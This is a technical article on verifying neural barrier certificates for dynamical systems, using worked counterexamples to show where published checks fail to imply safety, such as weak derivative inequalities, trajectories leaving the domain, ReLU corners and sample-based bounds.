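# Soundness gaps in verifying learned barrier functions

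## What a barrier function must satisfy to prove safety

In control theory, a barrier function is used to prove that a system never enters a region it must avoid, for example that an aircraft never hits an obstacle or a robot arm never strikes a person. The function assigns a number to each state of the system. This number must be zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever it must never be. The proof then shows that the system's motion can never take the function from zero or below to a positive value. Simulation cannot prove safety because engineers can simulate only some of the possible runs. A barrier function also avoids the need to compute every state the system can reach, which is often impractical for nonlinear systems.

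Much of the literature calls such a function a barrier certificate. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who in the 1940s found necessary and sufficient conditions for trajectories to stay inside a set. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie turned the idea into a verification method, using convex optimisation to search for polynomial barrier functions. More recent work trains a neural network instead. Networks can represent more complicated shapes than polynomials of modest degree, but training does not guarantee that the result is a barrier function, so the reliability of the safety claim depends on a separate check after training.

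### The conditions, and why they work

The system's state x is a point in n-dimensional space, and X is the region under study. The state changes according to the differential equation dx/dt = f(x), where the vector field f gives the velocity at each state. If f is locally Lipschitz (near any state its values change only at a limited rate), exactly one trajectory leaves each starting state. The system is safe if no trajectory that starts in the initial set X₀ and remains in X ever reaches the unsafe set X_U.

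As the system moves, the value of B changes at a rate that depends only on where the system currently is. This rate is the Lie derivative of B, the gradient of B times the vector field:

Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x) = Σᵢ (∂B/∂xᵢ) fᵢ(x).

Anyone who knows B and f can compute it at a given state without solving the differential equation, and the usefulness of the method rests on that. A barrier function has to meet three conditions:

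- Initial-set condition: B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
- Unsafe-set condition: B(x) > 0 for every x in X_U.
- Derivative condition: Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x in X with B(x) = 0.

Suppose a trajectory starts in X₀ and reaches X_U at some time T. Then B is at most zero at the start and positive at T. Since B varies continuously along the trajectory, there is a last moment before T at which B equals zero, and B is positive from then until T. Its rate of change at that moment therefore cannot be negative. But the derivative condition makes it negative there, so no such trajectory exists. The argument holds for any T, so the proof covers all future time.

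The safety guarantee does not cover motion outside X. In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) impose the derivative condition only inside a "working region" and note that the guarantee lasts only while the trajectory stays there. If no trajectory can leave X, the states with B ≤ 0 form a positively invariant set, meaning that no trajectory starting in the set ever leaves it.

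Published versions of the derivative condition differ. Prajna and Jadbabaie require only Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0. This leaves a gap in the safety argument, because a trajectory can cross from B < 0 to B > 0 with Ḃ = 0 at the crossing. Abate and colleagues use the strict inequality Ḃ < 0, as does *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). Ames and colleagues keep the weak inequality but also require the gradient of B to be nonzero where B = 0. *LLM2Cert* (2026) reverses the sign of B and requires both the strict inequality and a nonzero gradient. The gradient requirement is redundant there, because Ḃ is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

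### Conditions on the whole domain

The set where B = 0 is awkward to work with because it is thin, can have a complicated shape, and moves whenever B changes. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore offered a second version, which requires Ḃ ≤ 0 at every state in X. Any weighted average of two functions that satisfy this version also satisfies it, which makes convex optimisation possible. However, B can then never rise along any trajectory, even far inside the safe region where a rise would do no harm.

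Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, relaxed this to Ḃ ≤ λB for a fixed real number λ. Setting λ = 0 gives back the version of Prajna and Jadbabaie, a positive λ is more restrictive, and a negative λ is less so. With λ = −1 the condition becomes

Ḃ(x) + B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

Along a trajectory from X₀, eᵗB(x(t)) changes at the rate eᵗ(Ḃ + B), which is never positive, so B(x(t)) ≤ e⁻ᵗB(x(0)) ≤ 0 at all later times. B can now rise towards zero, but only at a rate no greater than its remaining distance from zero, so it never crosses zero. The non-strict inequality is enough here, with no requirement on the gradient. However, the condition also applies at states where B is positive, which no trajectory from X₀ visits, and it requires B to fall there at a rate of at least B. A function can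 therefore fail this condition and still be a valid barrier function under the original three.

### An example to check by hand

Consider the system dx/dt = −x on the box X = [−2, 2]ⁿ. Let X₀ be the ball |x| ≤ 1/2, where |x| is the Euclidean length, and let X_U be the part of the box with |x| ≥ 3/2. Every trajectory has the form x(t) = e⁻ᵗx(0) and moves straight toward the origin, so the system is safe and no trajectory leaves the box. The candidate barrier function is B(x) = |x|² − 1.

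On the initial ball, B is at most 1/4 − 1 = −3/4. On the unsafe set, it is at least 9/4 − 1 = 5/4. The gradient is 2x, so the Lie derivative is 2x · (−x) = −2|x|², which equals −2 on the zero level, the sphere |x| = 1. All three conditions therefore hold with a margin, in any number of dimensions. The whole-domain variant also holds, since Ḃ + B = −2|x|² + |x|² − 1 = −|x|² − 1, which is at most −1 everywhere. Any check that rejects this candidate is either incorrect or stopped too early, so the example is useful for comparing checks.

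### Systems with a control input

Many systems have an input u that a controller can choose, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, from a set U of allowed values. The usual model is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. A control barrier function does not presuppose a particular controller. It requires that for every state x in X there is an allowed input u with

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + B(x) ≤ 0.

Ames and colleagues work with h = −B, so that h ≥ 0 marks the safe states, and define the property through a supremum over the allowed inputs. They also allow any strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0 where the formula above has only B. They prove that any Lipschitz continuous controller whose input satisfies the inequality at every state keeps the system in the safe set, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the set's boundary. In practice, a quadratic program often uses the inequality as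 a filter, changing another controller's proposed input as little as possible to satisfy it.

A condition of the form "for every state there is an input" is harder to check than one about states alone. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) recalls a simpler condition that suffices when the inputs have no limits and B is smooth. No state may have B = 0, ∇B · g = 0 and ∇B · f > 0 together. This is enough because wherever ∇B · g is not zero, a large enough input in the right direction makes B fall.

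The shortcut is not enough when inputs are bounded, as they are for real actuators. Take dx/dt = x + u, which drifts away from the origin when u = 0, again with B = |x|² − 1. B passes the shortcut because ∇B · g = 2x is never zero on the zero level. The rate of change of B there is 2 + 2x · u. If inputs can have length up to 2, u = −2x lowers the rate to −2. If they can have length at most 1/2, the lowest achievable rate is +1, so B is not a control barrier function.

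### ReLU networks and their linear regions

The networks in this literature often consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is active at a state if z is positive there and inactive if z is negative. For a fixed activation pattern, meaning a fixed choice of which units are active, every max(0, z) is either z or 0, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula w · x + b. The states that share an activation pattern form a polyhedron called a linear region. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that a network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, a bound that exceeds 10³⁰ for N = 100.

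In one dimension the example has a ReLU version with just two units:

B(x) = |x| − 1 = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1.

Two units allow four activation patterns, but only two occur at more than a single point, one for x > 0, where B = x − 1, and one for x < 0, where B = −x − 1. B is at most −1/2 on the initial interval and at least 1/2 on the unsafe set. At x = 1 the slope is 1 and the velocity is −1, and at x = −1 both signs are reversed, so the Lie derivative is −1 at both points. Away from the origin, Ḃ + B = −|x| + |x| − 1 = −1, so the whole-domain inequality holds too.

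The network has a kink at x = 0, so it has no derivative there. This does not affect the original three conditions, because B(0) = −1 and the derivative condition applies only to states where B = 0. Larger networks usually have kinks where B = 0 as well. For example, the function |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 on the plane, which Zhang and colleagues build with the opposite sign from four ReLU units, has corners on its zero level. The derivative condition cannot be evaluated at these corners because the gradient does not exist there.

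### Training and the step after it

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a finite set of sample states. The loss in Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, has one term for each of the three conditions. Since a random sample almost never lands exactly on B = 0, the derivative term is computed over a belt of states where B is close to zero. Training sometimes lowered the loss by changing the network until no samples were left in the belt, which removed the penalty without helping to satisfy the condition. Peruffo and colleagues therefore rewarded samples in the belt that have a negative Lie derivative.

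A perfect training score shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A safety proof needs them to hold at every state, including the infinitely many between the samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for computing the loss over whole sets of states. With an ordinary loss, a separate verification step has to follow training.

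That step turns the question round and looks for a state that breaks a condition. The violation formula is:

there is an x in X such that (x ∈ X₀ and B(x) > 0) or (x ∈ X_U and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0).

If this formula has no solution, the conditions hold everywhere. For B = |x|² − 1, this can be checked by hand: no state has |x| ≤ 1/2 and |x|² > 1, none has |x| ≥ 3/2 and |x|² ≤ 1, and the Lie derivative is −2 where |x| = 1. (Peruffo and colleagues have Ḃ > 0 in the last part of the formula because they start from the weak inequality.) For a network, a program does the search, often an SMT solver, which decides whether a formula over real numbers has a solution. Peruffo and colleagues use Z3, only for polynomial formulas, and dReal, which also handles exponentials and trigonometric functions but attaches an error margin to any solution it reports.

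A state that solves the formula can also serve as new training data. Peruffo and colleagues used this in a loop known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). The learner trains a candidate on the samples and passes it to the verifier. The verifier tests the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions first and checks the derivative condition only if both hold, because the derivative condition takes the solver far longer. When the verifier finds a violating state, the program generates more points around it, shifts them along the gradient towards worse violations, and adds them all to the samples for the next round of training. The loop stops when the solver reports that no violation exists, or when time runs out. Their eight benchmark systems took between one and eight rounds, starting from 500 or 1,000 samples.

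Some of the returned states may be spurious. If the solver runs out of time on the derivative condition, the verifier instead searches a thin band around B = 0, and may return a state where B is not zero and the condition does not need to hold. Inside the loop, such states only lead to some extra training. Acceptance remains trustworthy, because if the band contains no violation, there is none at B = 0 either.

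### What a failed check means

A check is sound if it never accepts a function that fails the stated conditions. It is complete if it accepts every function that meets them, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that rejects every function is sound. Falsification is a separate task, which proves that a candidate fails by finding a state that actually violates the conditions.

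A candidate that a sound check does not accept may still be a valid barrier function. For example, a check that requires Ḃ < 0 on the entire box is sound for the derivative condition, but it rejects B = |x|² − 1 because Ḃ = 0 at the origin. The derivative condition does not apply there, since B = −1, so the check rejects B only because it is too strict. Real checks produce such false negatives in several ways. According to Ren and colleagues, some earlier methods for ReLU networks enclose the possible values of the Lie derivative in a set that is too large, and then reject because of values that never occur. Zhang and colleagues point to methods that fix one controller in advance and so may reject a control barrier function that would work with another. The solver can also run out of time before it reaches a result.

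Even a genuine violation of the conditions shows only that the candidate is not a valid barrier function, not that the system is unsafe. The function |x|² − 1/16 fails on the example system because it is positive at initial states with |x| = 1/2, but the system's safety is unaffected. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013), by Dai, Gan, Xia and Zhan, notes that failure to find a polynomial barrier function likewise does not show that the system is unsafe.

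Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved a partial converse, that under certain assumptions every safe system has a barrier function, even one with Ḃ ≤ 0 on the whole region. The sets must be closed and bounded, the vector field must be continuously differentiable, and some smooth function must decrease strictly along the motion at every state of the region. The last assumption fails if the region contains an equilibrium, because no function of the state changes where the velocity is zero. The linear example has an equilibrium at the origin, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, although |x|² − 1 is a barrier function for it. Where the theorem applies, it establishes only that some continuously differentiable barrier function exists, and a network of a given size may be unable to represent it.

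## When the checked conditions do not imply safety

If the violation formula leaves out some way for the system to become unsafe, an unsafe system can pass even when the solver's answer is correct. This can happen when B stops changing for an instant as it crosses zero, when a trajectory leaves the region under study, or when the zero level of a ReLU network has corners.

### A rate of zero at the crossing

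The weak inequality Ḃ ≤ 0, which Peruffo and colleagues use, can let an unsafe system pass. Consider a point that moves along a line at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, with X = (−2, 2). The initial set is X₀ = [−1, −1/2] and the unsafe set is X_U = [1/2, 1]. The system is plainly unsafe, since a point that starts at −1/2 arrives at 1/2 after one unit of time. Now take B(x) = x³ as the candidate barrier function:

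- On the initial set, B is at most −1/8.
- On the unsafe set, B is at least 1/8.
- The Lie derivative is 3x² · 1 = 3x². B is zero only at x = 0, and there Ḃ = 0.

All three conditions hold, so the violation formula has no solution. Z3 decides polynomial formulas exactly and would correctly report this, but the system is still unsafe.

Peruffo and colleagues' argument that the conditions imply safety fails because the derivative condition does not keep B from becoming positive along a trajectory. Along the trajectory from −1/2, B equals (t − 1/2)³, so B and its rate of change are both zero at t = 1/2. The rate is positive just before and just after, so B rises from negative to positive. Peruffo and colleagues credit their proposition to earlier work, and Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 condition, which predates neural barrier functions, already had this gap.

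The strict inequality Ḃ < 0 repairs the proof and rejects x³, whose rate at the crossing is zero. The weak inequality Ḃ ≤ 0 also works if the gradient ∇B is nonzero on the zero level. Adding a small push −ε∇B to the velocity, in the direction in which B falls fastest, changes the rate of B on the zero level to Ḃ − ε|∇B|². This rate is strictly negative, so no trajectory of the altered system crosses from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. As ε shrinks to zero, these trajectories approach the true one, which must therefore keep B ≤ 0 as well. With B = x³, the gradient is zero at x = 0, so the push vanishes there and the argument fails.

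The gradient repair also needs f to be locally Lipschitz, whereas Peruffo and colleagues assume only a continuous vector field. With the same sets, dx/dt = 3|x|^(2/3) and B(x) = x give a counterexample. The gradient is 1 everywhere and Ḃ = 0 at x = 0, yet the trajectory x(t) = (t − 1)³ runs from −1 to 1. This is the first counterexample in other coordinates, since dx/dt = 1 and y = x³ give dy/dt = 3|y|^(2/3). The strict inequality is the safer choice because it prevents the crossing without a Lipschitz assumption.

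A weak inequality is also enough if it holds in a band around the zero level. If Ḃ ≤ 0 wherever |B| < 0.05, a trajectory cannot cross zero, because B would have to increase through values between 0 and 0.05. The fallback search of Peruffo and colleagues covers exactly this band, so a barrier function that passes it has a sounder safety proof than one that passes their main check. The fallback would reject x³, since 3x² is positive everywhere in the band except at x = 0.

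Fossil, a software tool for training and verifying neural certificates, comes from the same line of work as Abate and colleagues' paper with the strict inequality. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) presents a newer prototype, built on Fossil, that also synthesises controllers. The prototype relies on SMT solvers for a formal guarantee of correctness, which depends on the inequality it passes to the solver. Anyone who uses a version of Fossil can test it by asking the verifier to check x³ on the system above, and if the verifier accepts x³, it is checking the wrong condition.

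Nobody seems to have reported a published barrier function that fails for this reason, and such failures should be rare. By Sard's theorem, if B is smooth enough, then for almost every constant c the function B − c has a nonzero gradient everywhere on its zero level. For example, the solver would find the violation if x³ were shifted by even a tiny nonzero c, because x³ − c is zero at the cube root of c, where its rate is positive. A network's trained weights are unlikely to put a zero gradient exactly on the zero level. Training also rewards a negative Lie derivative near the zero level, which pushes candidates away from this case.

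That argument is about likelihood and does not prove anything about a particular network. For three of the eight barrier functions in the paper by Peruffo and colleagues, those in four, six and eight dimensions, the gradient is provably nonzero. These functions are affine, so each has the same gradient everywhere, and that gradient cannot be zero because a constant B could not separate the initial set from the unsafe set. The paper plots the other five without giving their formulas, so a reader cannot check their gradients.

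### Trajectories that leave the domain

Peruffo and colleagues also limit their proposition to trajectories that stay in X, and changing the inequality does not remove that limit. A trajectory can leave X, pass through states where nobody has checked the derivative condition, and re-enter X on the unsafe side of the barrier function's zero level set.

Rotation about the origin shows how the checked conditions can hold without implying safety. Let dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁, so every state moves anticlockwise on a circle. Let X be the rectangle with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and −1/2, which lies below the origin. The initial set is a disc of radius 1/4 around (1, −1), the unsafe set is a disc of the same size around (−1, −1), and the candidate is B(x) = −x₁.

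On the initial set B is at most −3/4, and on the unsafe set it is at least 3/4. The Lie derivative is −dx₁/dt = x₂, which is at most −1/2 everywhere in X. The candidate therefore comfortably satisfies the strict inequality, and also the stronger condition that B decrease along trajectories throughout the domain. But the trajectory from (1, −1) leaves through the top edge, passes above the origin, re-enters through the same edge on the left and reaches (−1, −1) after three quarters of a turn. While the trajectory is outside X, B rises from about −1.3 to 1.3.

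To rule this out, the violation formula needs another clause:

or (x is on the border of X and B(x) ≤ 0).

If B is positive everywhere on the border, a trajectory from X₀ cannot leave the domain, because the derivative condition keeps B at or below zero until the trajectory reaches the border. The rotation example fails this test because B ≤ 0 on the right half of the top edge. The function |x|² − 1 on the box [−2, 2]ⁿ passes because it is at least 3 on the border.

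The clause is stricter than necessary. A boundary state with B ≤ 0 is acceptable if the velocity there points strictly into X, which takes one inequality per face to check when X is a box. If neither test succeeds, the proof holds only until the trajectory first leaves X.

In some benchmarks, every trajectory leaves the box in finite time. The obstacle-avoidance model in Peruffo and colleagues describes an aircraft that flies at constant speed v with heading φ, in a box where φ lies strictly between −90° and 90°. Its y-coordinate increases at the rate v cos φ, which is positive throughout the box. The aircraft must therefore leave at the far end, unless its heading approaches ±90°, in which case it leaves at the side. Safety for all time cannot be established here without some account of what happens outside the box.

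In the six- and eight-dimensional benchmarks, the unsafe set lies outside X, so no trajectory contained in X can enter it, whatever B is. The unsafe set is a small ball around the point whose coordinates are all −2, which is about 4.9 from the origin in six dimensions and 5.7 in eight. X has a radius of only 4 in the text, and 2 in the formula for the eight-dimensional case. Zhang and colleagues print the same sets for their eight-dimensional test. The numbers may be misprints, and the barrier functions may well be valid on a larger domain, but the proposition as printed does not show that they are.

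### Corners when a controller chooses the input

Since the corners of a ReLU network's zero level make up a vanishing share of it, it is tempting to check the condition everywhere else and ignore them. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. The system is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on the input u. The state has to stay within distance 3 of the origin. The candidate is the four-unit network from earlier, B(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, so the states with B ≤ 0 form a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), well inside the permitted disc.

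Wherever the gradient exists on the zero level, it is (±1, ±1). The input acts only on x₁, so ∇B · g is 1 or −1 there. For a smooth B and unlimited inputs, this nonzero value would be enough to establish safety.

At the top corner, (0, 1), the velocity is (u, 5), and two linear pieces of B meet there:

- To the right, B = x₁ + x₂ − 1. It changes at the rate u + 5, so it does not rise if u ≤ −5.
- To the left, B = −x₁ + x₂ − 1. It changes at the rate 5 − u, so it does not rise if u ≥ 5.

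Each piece has a suitable input, but no input suits both, and satisfying only one does not stop B from rising. The input u = −5 suits the right-hand piece but moves the state to the left, where B rises at a rate of 10. For any u, after a short time τ the state is near (uτ, 1 + 5τ), where B is about (|u| + 5)τ, so B rises at a rate of at least 5 whatever the controller does. Switching rapidly between u = −5 on the right and u = 5 on the left holds x₁ near zero, but x₂ still grows like e⁵ᵗ.

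Safety also fails far from the corner. Zhang and colleagues observe that |x₁| is at most 1 in the diamond, so x₂ increases there whenever it is above 1/5, and that the input does not appear in the equation for x₂. From (0, 1/2), where B = −1/2, x₂ grows at a rate of at least 3/2 while the state is in the diamond, so the state must leave within a third of a time unit.

The diamond's failure as a barrier does not make the system unsafe. A large enough input can quickly bring x₁ to about 5/2, where x₂ stops growing, and then hold the state near (5/2, 1/2), about 2.55 from the origin.

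Zhang and colleagues replace the smooth condition with one that also covers corners. At every state on the zero level, there must be an input u and an adjoining linear region such that the velocity does not point out of that region and B does not rise in it. At the top of the diamond, staying in the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, and keeping B from rising there requires u ≤ −5. For the left-hand region, the corresponding requirements are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No input satisfies both requirements for either region, so the condition correctly rejects the candidate.

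### Tangent cones and the case of a fixed controller

This condition is based on the tangent cone. At a point on the edge of a set, the tangent cone contains the directions in which a state can move without immediately moving away from the set at a nonzero rate. In Bouligand's formal definition, v belongs to the cone at x if the distance from x + tv to the set, divided by t, comes arbitrarily close to zero as t shrinks to zero. On a flat stretch of boundary, the cone is a half-space. At the top of the diamond, it is the downward wedge of directions with v₂ ≤ −|v₁|, which contains no velocity of the form (u, 5).

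Ren and colleagues use a second version, the Clarke tangent cone. It contains a direction only if, in the limit, moving that way from any point of the set near x also stays in the set. The two cones agree on flat stretches and at outward corners such as those of the diamond, but they can differ at inward corners. Take B(x) = min(x₁, x₂). The set with B ≤ 0 contains every point with at least one coordinate at most zero, so it is the plane with its upper-right quadrant cut out, and it has an inward corner at the origin. A state at the origin can move in the direction (1, −1), into the part where x₂ ≤ 0. From the nearby boundary point (0, 0.01), the same direction leads into the missing quadrant. So (1, −1) is in the Bouligand cone at the origin but not in the Clarke cone, which requires v₁ ≤ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0.

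By a theorem that Ren and colleagues take from a textbook by Clarke and others, a closed set is positively invariant under a locally Lipschitz f exactly when f(x) lies in the Bouligand cone at every boundary point. Requiring f(x) to lie in the Clarke cone at every boundary point is equivalent, even though the Clarke cone can be smaller, because f is continuous. If the velocity at the origin were (1, −1), the velocity at boundary points just above it would be almost the same and would already break the Bouligand condition there.

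From this Ren and colleagues derive a test for a ReLU network when the controller is fixed, so that the system is simply dx/dt = f(x). With the sign converted, it says that the set with B ≤ 0 is positively invariant if and only if, in every valid linear region, where B = w · x + b,

w · f(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary state x that belongs to the closed region.

Since the regions are closed, a corner belongs to all the regions that meet there, and the inequality has to hold for all the valid ones at once. Corners therefore need no separate treatment. No locally Lipschitz controller can work for the diamond, because its input at (0, 1) would have to be both at most −5 and at least 5.

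A linear region is valid if it has full dimension and the zero level of its own linear formula either passes through its interior or covers one of its facets, the flat faces of one dimension less. A region that touches the boundary only at a corner does not count, and including such regions could make the test reject a good barrier function. Suppose the safe set is the quadrant x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and every state moves straight down, with velocity (0, −1). No trajectory leaves the quadrant. Let B be

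- max(x₁, x₂) in the quadrant itself,
- x₂ in the upper-left quadrant and 10x₁ in the lower-right one,
- in the upper-right quadrant, x₂ above the diagonal and 10x₁ − 9x₂ below it.

These pieces form a continuous function. The last piece touches the safe set only at the origin, where (10, −9) · (0, −1) = 9, so a test that included that piece would report a violation. The product is 0 or −1 for every valid region.

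Besides a locally Lipschitz f, the theorem assumes that the set's boundary is exactly where B = 0, that its interior is exactly where B < 0, and that the set is the closure of its nonempty interior. This excludes flat patches where B is zero and places where B touches zero without crossing it. For example, if dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = −|x|, then B is never positive, so every state belongs to the set and no trajectory can leave. But at x = 0, the left-hand piece B = x rises at a rate of 1. Ren and colleagues have the solver search for states with w · x + b = 0, so it would count x = 0 as a violation. Their claim to falsify barrier functions, as well as verify them, depends on excluding such cases.

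The same assumption explains why a weak inequality is enough here when it was not for x³. If w were zero in a valid region, B would be zero on the entire region, and the assumption excludes such flat patches. So w is not zero in any valid region, and a piecewise linear function cannot flatten out gradually as x³ does. Leaving the domain is not a problem in the theorem either, because f is defined on the whole space, but it becomes one again when the inequality is checked only on a bounded box.

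The difference between the cones also matters when a controller chooses the input. The condition of Zhang and colleagues uses the Bouligand cone, although their main text calls it the Clarke cone. Consider dx₁/dt = 1 + u and dx₂/dt = 1 − u, again with B = min(x₁, x₂). The input must be at most −1 on the boundary above the origin and at least 1 on the boundary to the right. At the origin, u = −1 satisfies their condition because the velocity (0, 2) runs along the boundary. A controller that applies u = −2 when x₁ < x₂ and u = 2 otherwise keeps every trajectory in the set. No continuous controller can do this, because its input at the origin would have to be both at most −1 and at least 1. The condition can therefore certify a barrier function that only a discontinuous controller can use, whereas the theorem of Ames and colleagues on control barrier functions is about Lipschitz continuous controllers.

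### The slope of a ReLU unit at zero

Another way to handle kinks is to assign the ReLU function a derivative and treat B as smooth. The slope of max(0, z) is the Heaviside step function, which is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. Ren and colleagues object that this approach lacks mathematical rigour, and they criticise *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (Zhao and colleagues, 2022) and *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) for it.

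They argue that the usual invariance theorem requires a continuously differentiable B. Declaring a slope at z = 0 does not make a ReLU network continuously differentiable, so the theorem does not apply. This is correct, but they give no example of an invalid barrier function that passes such a check. Whether one can exist depends on which slope the check uses at z = 0.

If it uses a single value, there can. Machine-learning software commonly sets the slope at zero to 0. Consider the network

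B(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, −x) − max(0, x + 2) + 2.

For x between −2 and 2, this is B(x) = x, with slope 1. At x = 0, though, the first two units both have z = 0, so the software gives each a slope of 0. Only the third unit contributes, and the computed slope of B is −1. In the earlier example, dx/dt = 1, the initial set is [−1, −1/2] and the unsafe set is [1/2, 1]. The only state with B = 0 is x = 0, where the computed Lie derivative is −1 but the true one is 1. The candidate therefore passes all three conditions, including the strict inequality it would fail with the correct slope, and the system still enters the unsafe set.

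If the check instead allows every slope in the interval [0, 1] for a unit with z = 0, the computed slope of B in the example is 2s + 2t − 1, where s and t can each be anywhere between 0 and 1. This slope ranges from −1 to 3. Since some of these values are not negative, the check does not accept the candidate.

This holds in general. Each linear region that meets at a corner corresponds to some choice of slope 0 or 1 for the units with z = 0, so allowing all slopes in [0, 1] gives the vector w of every adjoining region, along with other vectors. If v · f(x) ≤ 0 for all of these vectors v at every state with B = 0, then the inequality of Ren and colleagues holds in every valid region. Under their assumptions, their theorem proves that the set is positively invariant.

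If the inequality is strict, the proof does not need the assumption about the boundary. A trajectory leaving a state x with B(x) = 0 initially moves in the direction f(x). This direction leads into an adjoining region or along its edge, where B changes at the rate w · f(x), which is negative.

If a method uses the whole interval of slopes at z = 0, the objection affects its published proof but not its acceptance of a barrier function. Counting a unit with z = 0 as both active and inactive, as Ren and colleagues do in their definition of activation, is also enough. If the sets that the two criticised methods use to enclose the Lie derivative allow for both slopes at z = 0, the barrier functions those methods accept are as sound as before, and only the theorem cited for them has to change.

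Rejections are less reliable, because the check can reject a valid barrier function. If the motion in the example is reversed to dx/dt = −1, B(x) = x becomes a valid barrier function with a true rate of change of −1. The interval gives rates from −3 to 1, so the check rejects B because of slopes that B does not have near x = 0.

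## Tests on sampled states

The way to check a trained barrier function that takes the least computation is to draw N states at random and evaluate the conditions at each. If no sample violates them, we can put a statistical upper bound on how common violations are, but we cannot rule them out.

### The 3/N bound

Let p be the probability that a random draw lands on a violating state. If the draws are independent, the probability that all N of them miss the violating states is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). For p above 3/N, this is less than e⁻³, or about 0.0498. N samples without a violation therefore give 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. For a million such samples, this bound is 0.000003.

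In many dimensions, a region with such a small share of the volume can still be wide. The box [−2, 2]⁶ has sides of length 4 and a volume of 4⁶ = 4,096. Three millionths of that is about 0.0123, the volume of a six-dimensional cube 0.48 wide. A million samples with no violations can therefore miss a cube of violating states 12% as wide as the box. In the two-dimensional box [−2, 2]², the same share would be a square only 0.007 wide. Detecting a six-dimensional cube one-tenth as wide with the same probability takes a million times as many samples.

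The bound holds only for fresh samples, because a network trained until it has no violations on a million states will show none when tested on those same states. Repeated testing also weakens the result. If a training loop tests one bad candidate after another, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, and eventually one probably will. A stricter confidence level fixes this, and lowering the chance of a fluke from one in 20 to one in 10¹⁶ only loosens the bound from 3/N to 37/N.

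The bound gives no useful information about the derivative condition, because random samples almost never land where B = 0 and will almost always miss even severe violations there. A useful test has to check the whole-domain version of the condition or sample from a band around the zero level.

### A small share can catch every trajectory

Even a correct bound on p does not limit the probability of an accident. Consider a system in the same box with one coordinate x₁ and five others, written together as y:

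dx₁/dt = 0.01 − |y|², dy/dt = −y.

The system starts with x₁ between −1 and −1/2 and |y| ≤ 1. It is unsafe when x₁ ≥ 1/2, and the candidate barrier function is B = x₁. The derivative condition fails at states with |y| ≤ 0.1. These states make up about five in 100 million of the band |B| < 0.05, so a test of a million random states from the band misses all of them about 19 times out of 20.

However, y shrinks towards zero along every trajectory. Once |y| is below 0.1, x₁ rises at a rate that approaches 0.01 until the system is unsafe. No trajectory leaves the box before then, because x₁ never falls below −3/2. The probability of an accident is therefore 1, even though almost no states violate the condition.

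Conversely, violating states are harmless if no trajectory from the initial set visits them. The bound on p applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, and the system's trajectories usually visit states in quite different proportions.

### What two early papers checked

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a controller and a barrier function together for groups of ground robots and drones. Each agent's barrier function depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. They mainly measured the "safety rate", the average share of time an agent spends at a safe distance from others. They trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024. The table gives their results for drones in a maze; the third column is calculated from the safety rate by multiplication.

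| Agents | Safety rate | Average number of agents too close at any moment | Steps that needed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0004 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 | 9.6% |
| 32 | 0.9987 | 0.04 | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.9956 | 4.5 | 16.6% |

The safety rate is the share of time that agents spend at a safe distance from everything else, so it does not measure how many runs were free of collisions. At a rate of 0.9956, four or five of the 1,024 drones are too close to something on average. Without the corrections, the rate is 0.9741, and about 27 drones are too close.

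The last column is less favorable to the barrier function. The program corrects any input proposed by the network that would break the derivative condition, which happened at about one step in six with 1,024 drones. The safety rate can therefore be high even when the function often fails its own conditions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that "our method still cannot guarantee that the agents are 100% safe". They attribute this to the difference between the training samples, where the conditions may all hold, and the states met in testing.

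Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, trained one function V to show both that a system reaches its goal and that it avoids unsafe states on the way. Subtracting a constant c from V gives the barrier function. Their abstract describes controllers "with safety and stability guarantees". Their theorems prove safety if V satisfies certain conditions at every state, but training encouraged those conditions only at randomly sampled points.

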